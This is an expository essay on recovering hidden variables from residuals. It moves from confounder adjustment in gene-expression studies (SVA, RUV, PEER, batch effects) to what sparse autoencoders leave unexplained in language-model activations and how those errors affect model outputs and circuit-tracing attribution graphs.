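Leek and Storey simulated 1,000 studies, each with 1,000 genes and 20 samples. The disease affected 300 genes and a hidden factor affected about 300, with some overlap. The permutation test found exactly one surrogate variable in 99.5 per cent of the studies, and its average correlation with the hidden factor was 0.95. The method selected only 30.5 per cent of the genes that the factor affected, and 9.9 per cent of the others, so it can recover a variable well from a rather poor list of genes.

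In a second simulation, the hidden factor had an average correlation of 0.5 with the disease, as in the toy case. The surrogate variable's correlation with the factor still averaged 0.94, but its standard deviation rose from 0.05 to 0.22, so the method must have done badly in some of the studies.

Leek and Storey also tested the method on kidney samples from 133 patients, in a study of how expression changes with age. They didn't tell the program which samples came from the cortex of the kidney and which from the medulla, but the strongest surrogate variable had a correlation of 0.86 with these tissue labels. At a false discovery rate of 5 per cent (meaning that about one reported gene in twenty should be false), the unadjusted analysis found 422 genes that change with age, and an analysis using the labels found 795. Using the surrogate variable instead of the labels recovered part of this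 difference. It yielded 538 or 563 genes (the paper gives both figures), 96 per cent of which were also found using the labels.

In a comparison of 15 breast tumours from carriers of two different mutations, the adjustment reduced the number of significant genes from 96 to 52. Leek and Storey attribute the drop to hidden differences among the tumours. Their explanation is plausible, but nobody had a record of the hidden variable to check it against.

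In the paper's yeast data, a few places in the genome each influence hundreds or thousands of genes. The 14 surrogate variables removed most of these influences without using any genetic data. This made it easier to detect variants that affect a nearby gene, and the number found rose from 1,604 to 1,894. But the influences removed were biological, because the method searches for anything that affects many genes together, whether it comes from the laboratory or the organism.

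### Why the residuals are not enough

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, show that methods of this kind all face the same equation. With one hidden variable, it is, for each gene,

observed difference = true effect + loading × *α*,

where the loading is the gene's sensitivity to the hidden variable and *α* measures how unevenly that variable is spread between patients and healthy people. The residuals give the loadings, which in the toy case are 0, 1, −2 and −1. They contain no information about *α*. If *α* is 2, the true effects are +4, 0, 0 and +2. If *α* is 0, they are +4, +2, −4 and 0, and the data fit equally well. This is the same ambiguity as in a regression with a missing variable, except that there are now thousands of outcomes that share one *α*.

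An extra assumption can settle the value of *α*. If a biologist knows that the disease does not affect gene B, then *α* must be 2, and the other three effects follow. A researcher could instead assume that the disease leaves at least half of the genes unaffected. In the toy case, only an *α* of 2 fits this assumption, because it makes two of the four effects zero and any other value makes at most one zero. Surrogate variable analysis relies on a similar assumption, because its fifth step works well only if the disease has little effect on most of the selected genes.

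### Control genes and factor models

A family of methods called RUV, for "remove unwanted variation", takes the first route. The researcher supplies a list of negative control genes that the variable of interest should not affect, and the simplest version looks for shared patterns in those genes alone. If the variable does affect them, RUV removes part of its effect along with the unwanted variation. Other versions use repeated measurements of the same sample, since any difference between those must be technical. *Multiple sclerosis risk variants regulate gene expression* used 575 housekeeping genes, which keep basic cell functions running, as negative controls. It chose between versions of RUV by checking how many of 193 previously established genetic effects each one detected.

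PEER (probabilistic estimation of expression residuals) is a factor model. Stegle, Parts and colleagues (2010) describe the approach behind it in *A Bayesian Framework to Account for Complex Non-Genetic Factors in Gene Expression*. It estimates the contributions of genetic variants, known variables and hidden factors together, and penalises unnecessary complexity. Geneticists mostly use PEER to look for variants that affect the expression of nearby genes. A variant that affects only one gene is unlikely to be mistaken for a hidden factor. Researchers often try several numbers of factors and keep the smallest that yields the most discoveries. *Multiomic QTL mapping reveals phenotypic complexity of GWAS loci* used 51 factors for stem cells on this basis. The number of discoveries does not show whether the additional ones are real. According to *PCA outperforms popular hidden variable inference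 methods for molecular QTL mapping*, PEER is by far the most popular method for this work, but ordinary principal components (the shared patterns from a singular value decomposition) perform better, and researchers do not agree on how to use PEER.

### Lost signal and false signal

A hidden variable that is correlated with the variable of interest can cause errors in both directions. Jaffe, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Practical impacts of genomic data “cleaning” on biological discovery*, showed how real signal can be lost, using data from stem cells that researchers had steered towards different tissues. They told SVA to protect only the effect of this treatment, and it found 27 surrogate variables. Removing these variables sharpened the differences between treatments but erased the difference between the sexes in *RPS4Y1*, a Y-chromosome gene whose measured expression had been more than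 256 times higher in male cell lines. Protecting sex as well preserved this difference. The cleaning also hid the failure of some cell lines to switch on a gene that the treatment normally activates. Jaffe and colleagues warn that nobody can explore the cleaned data freely, because any effect that the researcher did not name in advance may be gone.

The opposite error can occur even when the batches are recorded. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, reanalysed a comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with a generic version, in which the treatments were unevenly spread over 17 chips. They used ComBat, a program that subtracts estimated batch effects while preserving the differences between treatments, then tested the corrected data as though there had been no batches. They found 2,011 genes that differed between the drugs.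 When they instead left the data uncorrected and included the batch in the regression, they found 11. Some of the other 2,000 differences may be real, but the data do not support them.

The corrected data look more informative than they are. Suppose one batch has one sample from group A and five from group B, and the other has five from A and one from B. Only comparisons within a batch are free of batch effects, and each batch has a single sample from one of the groups. The variance of the estimated difference is then 1.8 times what a researcher would calculate for six samples against six. Multiplying every sample count by a hundred leaves this ratio unchanged. Nygaard and colleagues confirmed the problem by putting random numbers through the procedure, which still produced too many small *p*-values. Jaffe and colleagues warn of a similar problem with testing data after subtracting surrogate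 variables. The variables should go into the regression instead, as in Leek and Storey's last step.

### Benchmarks and single cells

*Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared seven methods using many laboratories' measurements of cells from a family of four. In the balanced design, every batch included all three family members under study, while in the confounded design, each batch included only one of them, with five batches per person. ComBat separated the three people well in the balanced design but not in the confounded one, whereas SVA and a version of RUV gave good results for gene expression in both. This was possible because the five batches for one person still differed from one another, which showed what a batch effect looked like. With only one batch per person, no calculation could have separated batch effects from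 differences between people. The most reliable method was to measure a sample from the fourth family member in every batch and divide by the result.

Newer studies often measure expression in individual cells and then add up the measurements for each cell type in each donor. Prieto León, De Troyer and colleagues (2025), in *Removal of unwanted variation in pseudobulk analysis of single-cell RNA sequencing data*, tested three versions of RUV on such data. They divided healthy people into two mock treatment groups and added artificial differences to 10 per cent of the genes, so they knew which genes should differ. When the groups were unevenly spread over the processing cohorts, analysing the data without accounting for the cohorts produced too many false discoveries. Two of the versions kept false discoveries under control if the researchers estimated the hidden factors separately for each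 cell type, but the third did not.

They then compared people with lupus to healthy people, using data in which two of the four cohorts contained only healthy people. A simple analysis of one type of immune cell found 1,727 genes that seemed to differ. Of these, 1,012 also differed between cohorts among healthy people, which makes their link to lupus suspect, although a gene can respond to both lupus and processing. RUV's results also depended on the choice of control genes. With one published list, it found 127 genes that none of the other analyses did, and with another list it found 112 different ones.

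Single-cell data also contain many zeros, which the older methods handle badly. Xue, Yazar and colleagues (2023), in *Pitfalls and opportunities for applying latent variables in single-cell eQTL analyses*, ran PEER on blood cells from 980 people and found that its fifth, sixth and seventh factors were perfectly correlated, so two of them added nothing. Leaving out genes with almost no expression and rescaling the rest largely solved this. Du, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering causal relationships in single-cell omic studies with causarray*, replace the linear model with one designed for counts. They also analyse each cell type separately, because otherwise the strongest hidden factors reflect the differences between cell types. *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration* (2026) argues that researchers should not combine batches at all if the batch effect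 really differs between cell types.

### Identifying a recovered variable

A surrogate variable can improve every prediction in a study even if no one knows what it represents. Leek and Storey estimate a set of patterns that together can reproduce the effects of the hidden factors, without trying to estimate each factor individually. If age and processing date are both missing from the model, for example, the first surrogate variable may be a mixture of the two.

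To identify a hidden variable, investigators usually compare it with whatever records they have about the samples. *SNPs2ChIP* describes a study in which many of these records were missing. The researchers used the samples that had records to test each surrogate variable against the recorded properties, and labelled it as probably biological or probably technical. They then removed only the variables that were not linked to the biology they wanted to study.

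The genes that correlate with a factor can also suggest what it represents. In *Regulatory sites for splicing in human basal ganglia*, many of the 13 PEER factors followed RNA quality or the batch in which the laboratory prepared the samples, and nine were closely related to the brain region. The tenth was strongly correlated with the gene for the dopamine transporter, which is active almost exclusively in dopamine-producing neurons. That factor probably reflects how many of those neurons each sample contained, which someone could check by counting them.

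Spencer Jones could calculate in advance how large each of the shared residuals of the Moon, Mercury and the Sun should be if the clock was wrong, which helped him trace them to the Earth's rotation. Geneticists rarely have a theory that predicts how strongly a bad reagent or a warm room will affect each gene, so they depend more on records. Even a match with a record may not reveal the cause. In the stem cell data, the second-strongest pattern closely followed the date the laboratory scanned the samples, but Jaffe and colleagues think such dates usually stand in for something unmeasured that changed at the same time.

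## What sparse autoencoders leave out of a language model's activations

Geneticists can reconstruct a hidden variable from the residuals of thousands of genes. The error of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) provides similar data, because it has thousands of coordinates and researchers can compute it for as much text as they like. They have found that much of this error is predictable, but its causes are still uncertain.

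### From activation to error

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer computes an activation **x** for every token. The SAE's encoder estimates how strongly each direction in the dictionary is present:

**f** = σ(**W**(**x** − **b**) + **c**).

The matrix **W** has one row per direction, **b** and **c** are constant vectors, and σ is a rule that sets most of the strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining direction by its strength and adds them to **b**, which gives the reconstruction **x̂** and leaves the SAE error **x** − **x̂**. Training adjusts the matrix, the constants and the directions to minimise the average of

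|**x** − **x̂**|² + a penalty for activity.

Two versions of σ are common. TopK keeps the *k* largest strengths and needs no penalty. JumpReLU keeps every strength above a threshold learned separately for each direction, and its penalty is proportional to the number of active directions. A typical SAE has tens of thousands of directions or more and uses about 60 for each token.

### A floor above zero

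Larger dictionaries leave smaller errors. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI found that a power law in the dictionary's size fits the error best when a constant is added, which implies that the error would level off above zero however large the dictionary became. In a note for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn called what SAEs miss "dark matter", with very rare features in mind. Others now use the term for the whole SAE error.

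Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar floor in Google's Gemma 2 9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. For SAEs at layer 20 with *N* directions, their fit is

fraction of variance unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × *N*^(−0.317).

This gives 31 per cent for 16,000 directions and 22 per cent for a million. Halving the part above the floor takes about nine times as many directions. The floor is extrapolated beyond the sizes anyone measured. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that it describes one fitted curve and does not prove that every method must leave an error.

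### One direction that hides the others

The fraction of variance unexplained can also be misleadingly small. Many language models produce a few enormous values, called massive activations, often at the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of ten models, between 70 and 99.9 per cent of the variance lay along a single direction. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so

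total fraction unexplained ≈ (1 − *w*) × fraction unexplained in all other directions,

where *w* is the dominant direction's share of the variance. Their SAEs for the Chinese model Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but missed 33 per cent of the variance in the other directions.

As a remedy, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards. Astronomers studying the Moon's motion similarly had to subtract the large effects before they could study a small one. The remedy cut the error in the other directions by 34 per cent for Qwen, but by less than 5 per cent for the other models they tested, so most of the error has some other source.

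### Predicting the error

Engels and colleagues asked how much of the error they could predict from the activation itself. They used 329 publicly available SAEs for three models: Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the models and dropped the first 200 or so tokens of each, which SAEs reconstruct with less error. That left about 247,000 activations. They fitted regressions to 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000.

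A linear function of the activation predicted 70 to 95 per cent of the variance in the error's squared length, but less in the first and last few layers. It was a much better predictor than the token's identity, except in the first few layers, so difficult words alone do not explain the large errors.

Predicting the whole error vector, including its direction, was harder. The best linear map explained between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance, depending on the SAE, and explained less when the dictionary was larger or more directions were active. Shi and colleagues point out that these scores are averages over the vector's coordinates, which is not quite the same as the share of the error's total variance.

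Such a test would find nothing in the residuals of an ordinary regression. But an SAE can use only a limited number of directions, so its residuals can contain patterns that a simple linear map would capture.

Larger SAEs also mostly fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, but their errors are smaller. Engels and colleagues could predict a larger SAE's squared error on each token well by multiplying a small SAE's squared error on that token by a constant.

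### Linear and nonlinear error

A small example shows why it matters whether an error is linear. Suppose activations contain two properties with perpendicular directions. The first has a strength of 0, 1, 2 or 3, equally often, and the second independently has a strength of 0 or 2. The dictionary has a direction only for the first property, and the encoder sets strengths below 1.5 to zero.

In this example, the missing feature causes the error along the second direction. That error always equals the strength of the second property, so a linear map can compute it directly from the activation. The encoder's threshold causes the error along the first direction, which is 0, 1, 0 and 0 at the four strengths of the first property. This error is almost entirely nonlinear, since the best straight line explains only 7 per cent of its variance.

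Engels and colleagues divided real errors in the same way. They called the part that the linear map predicted the linear error, and the rest the nonlinear error. In the middle layers they studied most closely, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided that the number of active directions stayed the same. Only the linear error shrank. They inferred that features which a larger dictionary would learn must be in the linear part, and called these absent features. This gives a division into three:

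- **Absent features:** the part of the error above the fitted floor, which should disappear as the dictionary grows.
- **Linear error:** the linearly predictable part that remains at the floor.
- **Nonlinear error:** everything that the linear map cannot predict.

For the SAE with 16,000 directions, the linearly predictable and unpredictable parts were about equal. Combining that with the fitted curve gives the rough figures below, as percentages of the activation's variance.

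| Directions | Total unexplained | Absent features | Linear error | Nonlinear error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 31 | 12 | 3 | 16 |
| 131,000 | 25 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| 1 million | 22 | 3 | 3 | 16 |
| No limit | 19 | 0 | 3 | 16 |

The 3 per cent is a small difference between two uncertain numbers, so it could easily be wrong by half or more. As the dictionary grew, the nonlinear error stayed flat only in certain layers and fell somewhat in the others examined.

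### Tests on the two parts

If the nonlinear error consisted of features the SAE had not yet learned, it should behave like a sum of features. Suppose two features at right angles have strengths of 3 and 4 when present and 0 when absent. The squared length of their sum is 0, 9, 16 or 25, depending on which are present. Multiplying the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 4, then adding the results, gives the same numbers, so the squared length is a linear function of the activation. This should still be approximately true with many features that overlap slightly and vary in strength.

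Engels and colleagues found that linear functions predicted the squared length of whole activations almost perfectly, that of the linear error fairly well, and that of the nonlinear error noticeably less well. This suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error.

They also trained a new SAE on each part of the error from the SAE with 16,000 directions. The SAE trained on linear error left 54 per cent of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on nonlinear error left 59 per cent. The nonlinear-error SAE's features also scored about five percentage points lower on interpretability, measured by whether a language model could predict from a written description where a feature would be active. These differences are consistent with the first test, but they are small. Both parts of the error also worsened the language model's predictions roughly in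 proportion to their size.

Engels and colleagues then tried to reduce the nonlinear error. They first replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, a slower procedure that searches the same dictionary for a better combination of directions for each activation. The total error fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. Poor choices by the encoder therefore probably explain little of the nonlinear error, unless gradient pursuit makes similar mistakes.

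Their other approach used information from earlier in the network. The activation at layer 20 is the sum of the activation at layer 19 and the outputs of two components between them. They tested whether SAE reconstructions of these three quantities could predict the layer-20 error. Each predicted 4 to 14 per cent of the nonlinear error and 6 to 10 per cent of the total error.

### Does the SAE make its own nonlinear error?

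All of these results are measurements. In an appendix, Engels and colleagues propose an explanation, in which an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense part that no small set of directions can capture. The error then has three sources:

SAE error = dense part + absent features + introduced error.

The introduced error comes from the SAE's mistakes about the directions and strengths of the features it has learned. They hypothesize that the linear error consists mostly of absent features and the dense part, while the nonlinear error is mostly introduced error.

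To test the method on activations of known composition, they treated the output of one SAE, which is a sum of known directions, as if it were an activation. They passed it through the SAE again with some directions removed. They added random noise to the input to simulate the dense part, and noise to the output to simulate introduced error. Their estimates correlated with the amount of noise added at 0.98 for the dense part and 0.90 for the introduced error.

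As with Yang and colleagues' simulated traits, this shows that the method can recover a known answer. But it failed on artificial activations built from random directions instead. The curve that should have been flat was a parabola, even with no noise added. The method therefore depends on how features are arranged, which nobody knows for real activations.

Algebra also limits what the split can show. The error is **x** − **x̂**, and a linear map can reproduce **x** exactly, so any part of the error that a linear map fails to predict must come from **x̂**. The nonlinear error is therefore always the part of the SAE's output **x̂** that is not a linear function of the activation **x**, with its sign reversed. Engels and colleagues note that although the SAE's output predicts about half of the nonlinear error, this figure may be misleading because that output was used to calculate the error.

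Even an SAE with a flawless encoder could leave some nonlinear error if its dictionary were incomplete. A language model seems to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. Separating overlapping features correctly takes a nonlinear calculation, and a linear map can recover only part of a missing feature that overlaps with others. An SAE can also introduce partly linear error itself, for example by making every reconstruction 10 per cent too short. Reconstructions from Gemma Scope, Google's collection of SAEs for the Gemma models, are about 10 per cent too short, although Engels and colleagues checked that this does not account for most of the linear error.

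### Rare features

The most direct evidence is for absent features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list every London borough, but an SAE with 34 million directions had features for only about 60 per cent of them.

In a simple model from *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025), every feature is either present or absent and takes one direction to represent. An autoencoder with *N* directions then does best by representing the *N* most common features, so it misses the rarer ones. If the *i*-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/*i*^(1+α), the remaining error is proportional to *N*^(−α). Rare features can therefore account for the falling part of the curve, but not for the floor, because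 the error in this model falls towards zero as *N* grows.

Features that are rare in general text may be common in a particular field, so SAEs for specialised text provide a practical test. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using layer 20 of two Gemma models. Their SAEs explained roughly 15 to 20 per cent more variance than Gemma Scope's at every level of sparsity. The medical SAEs had directions for infectious mononucleosis and for the hair cells of the ear, where Gemma Scope's had directions for "often", "a" and "an". A linear map also predicted less of the medical SAEs' error, leaving a larger share of it nonlinear, as one would expect if medical features had been part of the linear error. However, exam questions are fairly uniform, so some of the gain may come from covering a narrower range of text.

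Another approach keeps the original SAE and trains a second one to predict its errors. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows that combining SAEs this way is equivalent to joining their dictionaries. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025), Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues used this approach on three kinds of text, adding 1,024 directions, of which about five were active at a time. The table gives the share of variance explained.

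| Text | Model | First SAE alone | With the second SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.1% | 71.6% |
| Chemistry | Llama-3.1-8B | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| Russian | Qwen-2.5-7B | 45.5% | 72.5% |
| Russian | Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| UN debates | Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| UN debates | Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 75.6% |

For Russian text in Qwen, the second SAE removed half of the unexplained variance. The gain does not depend on training on the first SAE's errors. Koriagin and colleagues also tried adding the same number of directions to the first SAE and training only those. This extended SAE explained just as much of the UN debates, with slightly more directions active.

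On general text, the first SAE alone explained 71.9 per cent for Qwen. Adding the second brought chemistry and Russian up to about this level, but recovered almost none of the 28 per cent missing from general text. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) tried a second SAE on the errors of one trained on Wikipedia articles and found no significant improvement. A second SAE seems to help most when the first was trained on text unlike the text being analysed.

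An SAE can also reconstruct activations well while missing the rare features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with artificial activations made from 3,200 known feature directions in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, the SAEs explained 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, almost all of them common ones.

### Dense structure

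An SAE can use only a few directions at a time, so it is poorly suited to anything present in every activation. Gao and colleagues suggested that part of each activation is unstructured, like random noise. As a baseline, they trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise with the same number of dimensions. Increasing the dictionary size tenfold reduced the error on noise by about 9 per cent. On activations from GPT-2, an older language model, it reduced the part of the error that falls with dictionary size by 45 per cent. A noisy component would therefore add error that falls so slowly that it looks much like a floor. This makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that real activations contain such a component.

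Many SAEs have some "dense" directions, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Researchers had suspected that these were accidents of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They removed everything along an SAE's dense directions from the activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned almost no dense directions. When they removed the same number of ordinary directions instead, the new SAE learned dense ones again. The dense structure must therefore have been in the activations rather than created by SAE training.

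Some of these directions have a recognisable role. They track the token's position in a sentence or paragraph, its part of speech, or the first letter of the word the model is about to produce. Others affect how confident the model is in its prediction. These directions often come in opposite pairs because an SAE cannot give a direction a negative strength, so it needs two directions to represent both halves of a line.

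The experiment shows that activations contain meaningful dense structure, but the SAE had captured the part that Sun and colleagues studied. It is still unknown how much more of this structure is in the SAE's error.

### Curved structure

Some features vary along a curve. For example, language models represent the days of the week as points around a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with a few directions, or with many, each active on a short arc. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added directions, up to several dozen.

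A large dictionary may use its directions to divide common curves more finely instead of learning rare features. Suppose the loss on a curved feature falls as *n*^(−β) when the SAE uses *n* directions for it, and feature frequencies fall off as before. If β is larger than α, the number of features the SAE finds grows in proportion to its size, *N*. If β is smaller, the number grows only as *N*^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as large would find only five times as many features. In one of their simulations, a single curved feature took up so many directions that an SAE with 100 million directions found only 3 million features.

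The total loss would then fall as *N*^(−0.05), or about 11 per cent for each tenfold increase in size. Such a slow decline would be hard to tell from a true floor over the range of dictionaries that researchers can practically train.

Whether this happens in practice is an open question. Michaud and colleagues obtained β ≈ 0.05 with artificial spheres of six to eight dimensions, on which every point had the same strength. When they let the strength vary, which is probably more realistic, extra directions stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension. They also searched Gemma Scope for nearly identical directions, which are a sign that an SAE is dividing up a curve, and found few. But Shi and colleagues cite tests on Llama-3.1-8B in which five kinds of SAE levelled off only when they had far more directions than the number of dimensions each curved feature occupied.

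### Structure spread over several layers

An SAE normally reconstructs activations from one layer at a time, but a network may build up a feature over several layers. Anthropic researchers have trained crosscoders, which are SAEs that read and reconstruct several layers at once. Many crosscoder features are present across most layers, and some gradually change direction from layer to layer. The layers may represent such a feature jointly, or one layer may create it and later ones strengthen it.

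Shi and colleagues point out that neither possibility forces an SAE to make errors at a single layer. Whatever a feature's history, its contribution to the activation at that layer is a vector, which a dictionary could include. Engels and colleagues predicted 6 to 10 per cent of the error from earlier components, so other layers do contain some useful information, but this is the weakest candidate explanation for the error's size.

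### Faults in the fitting

Some error comes from imperfect training. A penalty on the sum of the strengths, which older SAEs used, makes all the strengths too small. Directions that never become active waste part of the dictionary. The encoder also fails to choose the best combination of directions. The improvement of 3 to 5 per cent from gradient pursuit suggests that this fault is minor.

Some of the error can also come from the decoder. Claflin trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from the strengths of its features, which reduced the error by 23.4 per cent. A linear function of the strengths made up 95.5 per cent of the correction. Adding such a function to the reconstruction has the same effect as changing the decoder's directions, so most of the gain could have come from fitting the decoder better. The comparison also limited the SAE to its 250 strongest features per token,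 and the decoder's directions may not have been ideal for that subset. The other 4.5 per cent came from products of pairs of features, which is evidence that the non-additive effects that undermine Mill's method of residues were present but small here.

A dictionary can also be wrong without leaving any error. Suppose feature 2 occurs only with feature 1, as the word "short" occurs only among words that begin with S. A correct dictionary has the directions **d**₁ and **d**₂ and uses both for "short". A dictionary with **d**₁ and **d**₁ + **d**₂ also reconstructs every activation perfectly, but needs only one direction each time. The sparsity penalty therefore favours it, even though its direction for words beginning with S is inactive on "short". Shi and colleagues describe a real instance in Gemma 2 2B, involving the same word. Similarly, a regression on two perfectly correlated variables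 can have a badly wrong slope and a residual of zero.

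## What the unexplained part does to a language model's behaviour

The fraction of variance unexplained measures the size of an SAE's errors, but errors of the same size can affect a language model's output differently. The model's later layers rely heavily on some directions in an activation and barely use others. A small error in a heavily used direction can therefore degrade the output more than a large error in a direction that is barely used.

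### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

Suppose an activation has two independent parts, with variances of 99 and 1, and later layers use only the smaller part. An SAE that reproduces the larger part perfectly and omits the smaller one leaves only 1 per cent of the variance unexplained, but it loses everything the later layers use. An SAE that does the reverse leaves 99 per cent unexplained but doesn't change the model's output.

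For small changes there is a simple formula. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction shifts it by some vector **v**. If **g** is the gradient of an output, the direction in which that output rises fastest, the output changes by roughly

**g** · **v** = |**g**| |**v**| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The fraction of variance unexplained depends on the length of **v** and not on the angle. The activations of GPT-2 small have 768 dimensions, and in so many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to **g**. The typical size of cos θ is 1/√768, or about 0.036, so a shift directly along **g** would have about 28 times the effect of a random shift of the same length.

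A more direct test is to put the reconstruction into the running model and measure how its predictions change. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If *p* stands for the original probabilities and *q* for the new ones, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum of *p* ln(*p*/*q*) over all tokens. It is zero when the probabilities stay the same, and about 0.09 when those of two tokens change from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. Researchers also use the cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability) for the tokens that actually came next, which rises as the predictions get worse.

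### Gurnee's test

In March 2024 Wes Gurnee ran this test on GPT-2 small with two million tokens of web text. For each activation he measured the distance to the SAE's reconstruction, then chose a random point at the same distance. The average KL divergence for the reconstruction was 2.2 to 4.5 times that for the random point, depending on the layer. The gap remained when he changed the activation of only one token, and reconstructions that were too short did not explain it. Gurnee called the errors pathological. He thought SAEs might be making systematic mistakes, in which case smaller errors might not make the reconstructions more faithful.

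The explanation lay largely in how the random points were chosen. Gurnee had picked their directions evenly from all possible ones, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions, with a standard deviation of 10 in five of them and 1 in the other 95, and the model responds only to those five. An evenly chosen random shift has on average 5 per cent of its squared length in the five important dimensions, while a random shift that varies in the same pattern as the activations has 84 per cent there. The second kind would disturb the model much more, even though no SAE produced it.

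Finding a fair comparison took more than one attempt. In a 2024 interim report, Stefan Heimersheim generated random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and moved each activation towards one of them. This also subtracts part of the original activation, and the subtraction itself has a strong effect. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) instead used the difference between two such random vectors, or between two unrelated real activations. Heimersheim then added a note to his interim report saying that the flawed baseline might explain much of one of its main results.

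With the new baselines, the random shifts generally changed the predictions about as much as the SAE reconstructions did. At layer 6, the two effects were nearly equal for SAEs of various sparsities. The match still varied considerably between layers, so Engels and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they say that Gurnee's effect disappears in these follow-ups.

A null baseline should match the real data in everything except the property being tested. Gurnee's random points were the right distance from the original activations, but their directions had the wrong distribution. His test therefore could not distinguish a fault specific to SAEs from the ordinary effect of changing an activation in a direction where activations vary.

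However, the reconstructions still do as much damage as they did before the correction. Even when an SAE explains 90 per cent of the variance, the other 10 per cent can affect the model's behaviour. On average, the unexplained part affects GPT-2 about as much as a shift of the same length made from differences between real activations.

The effect of an SAE's errors on a model's predictions depends on how the SAE was trained as well as on the size of the errors. Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output probabilities. These SAEs generally reconstruct activations less accurately than ordinary SAEs but change the predictions less.

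The model's response isn't always proportional to the size of a shift. Heimersheim found that turning a real GPT-2 activation in a random direction had little effect until the angle reached about 40 degrees, whereas artificial activations had no such plateau. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) tried to build realistic activations out of SAE directions. Imitating the statistics and geometry of real combinations helped, but the synthetic activations still lacked the plateaus. A list of active features may therefore omit some property that affects the model's behaviour, even if each feature is real.

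### Error nodes in circuit explanations

Researchers also want to know how one feature leads to another and eventually to an output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a widely used method for this, developed at Anthropic. Each layer of a language model contains an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The method replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output instead of rebuilding an activation. A feature detected at one layer can contribute to the predicted outputs of that layer and all later ones.

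When a transcoder replaces a model's MLPs, errors build up from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features and left about 11.5 per cent of the MLP outputs unexplained. They tested it on prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. With the transcoder in place of the MLPs, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of these prompts.

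To study a particular prompt, they therefore run the original model on it, record each MLP's output **y** and the transcoder's prediction **ŷ**, and add the difference **y** − **ŷ** back as a correction at every layer and token. They also fix the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their recorded values. The rewritten model then gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for the given input, because the corrections are specific to it. The agreement is guaranteed, so it is not evidence for the explanation. An astronomer could similarly match any set of observations by adding each night's residual to that night's prediction.

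The result is an attribution graph, a diagram whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the output and the corrections, which are called error nodes. Each edge shows the direct effect of one node on another. Error nodes have edges leading out but none leading in, so if a feature became active mainly because of an error node, the trace stops there.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both start from the absolute values of the edge weights, scaled so that the weights into each node add up to 1.

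- **Completeness** is the share of a node's input that comes from tokens and features instead of error nodes, averaged over all nodes, with more weight for those that influence the output more.
- **Replacement** is the share of the total influence on the output that can be followed all the way back to the input tokens without passing through an error node.

Suppose a graph is a chain of four links from the input to the output, and at every link 90 per cent of the influence comes from the previous node and 10 per cent from an error node. Its completeness score is 0.9, but its replacement score is 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. With eight links, completeness stays at 0.9 but replacement falls to about 0.43. A long explanation can therefore be nearly complete at every step and still leave more than half of the influence untraced.

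Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. On the same prompt, separate transcoders for each layer scored almost as high for completeness, at 0.78, but only 0.37 for replacement. Explanations built from separate transcoders also tend to have longer chains.

Researchers prune the graphs that people read, so these graphs explain less than the full ones. In one example, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, counting the removed nodes as errors. The default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

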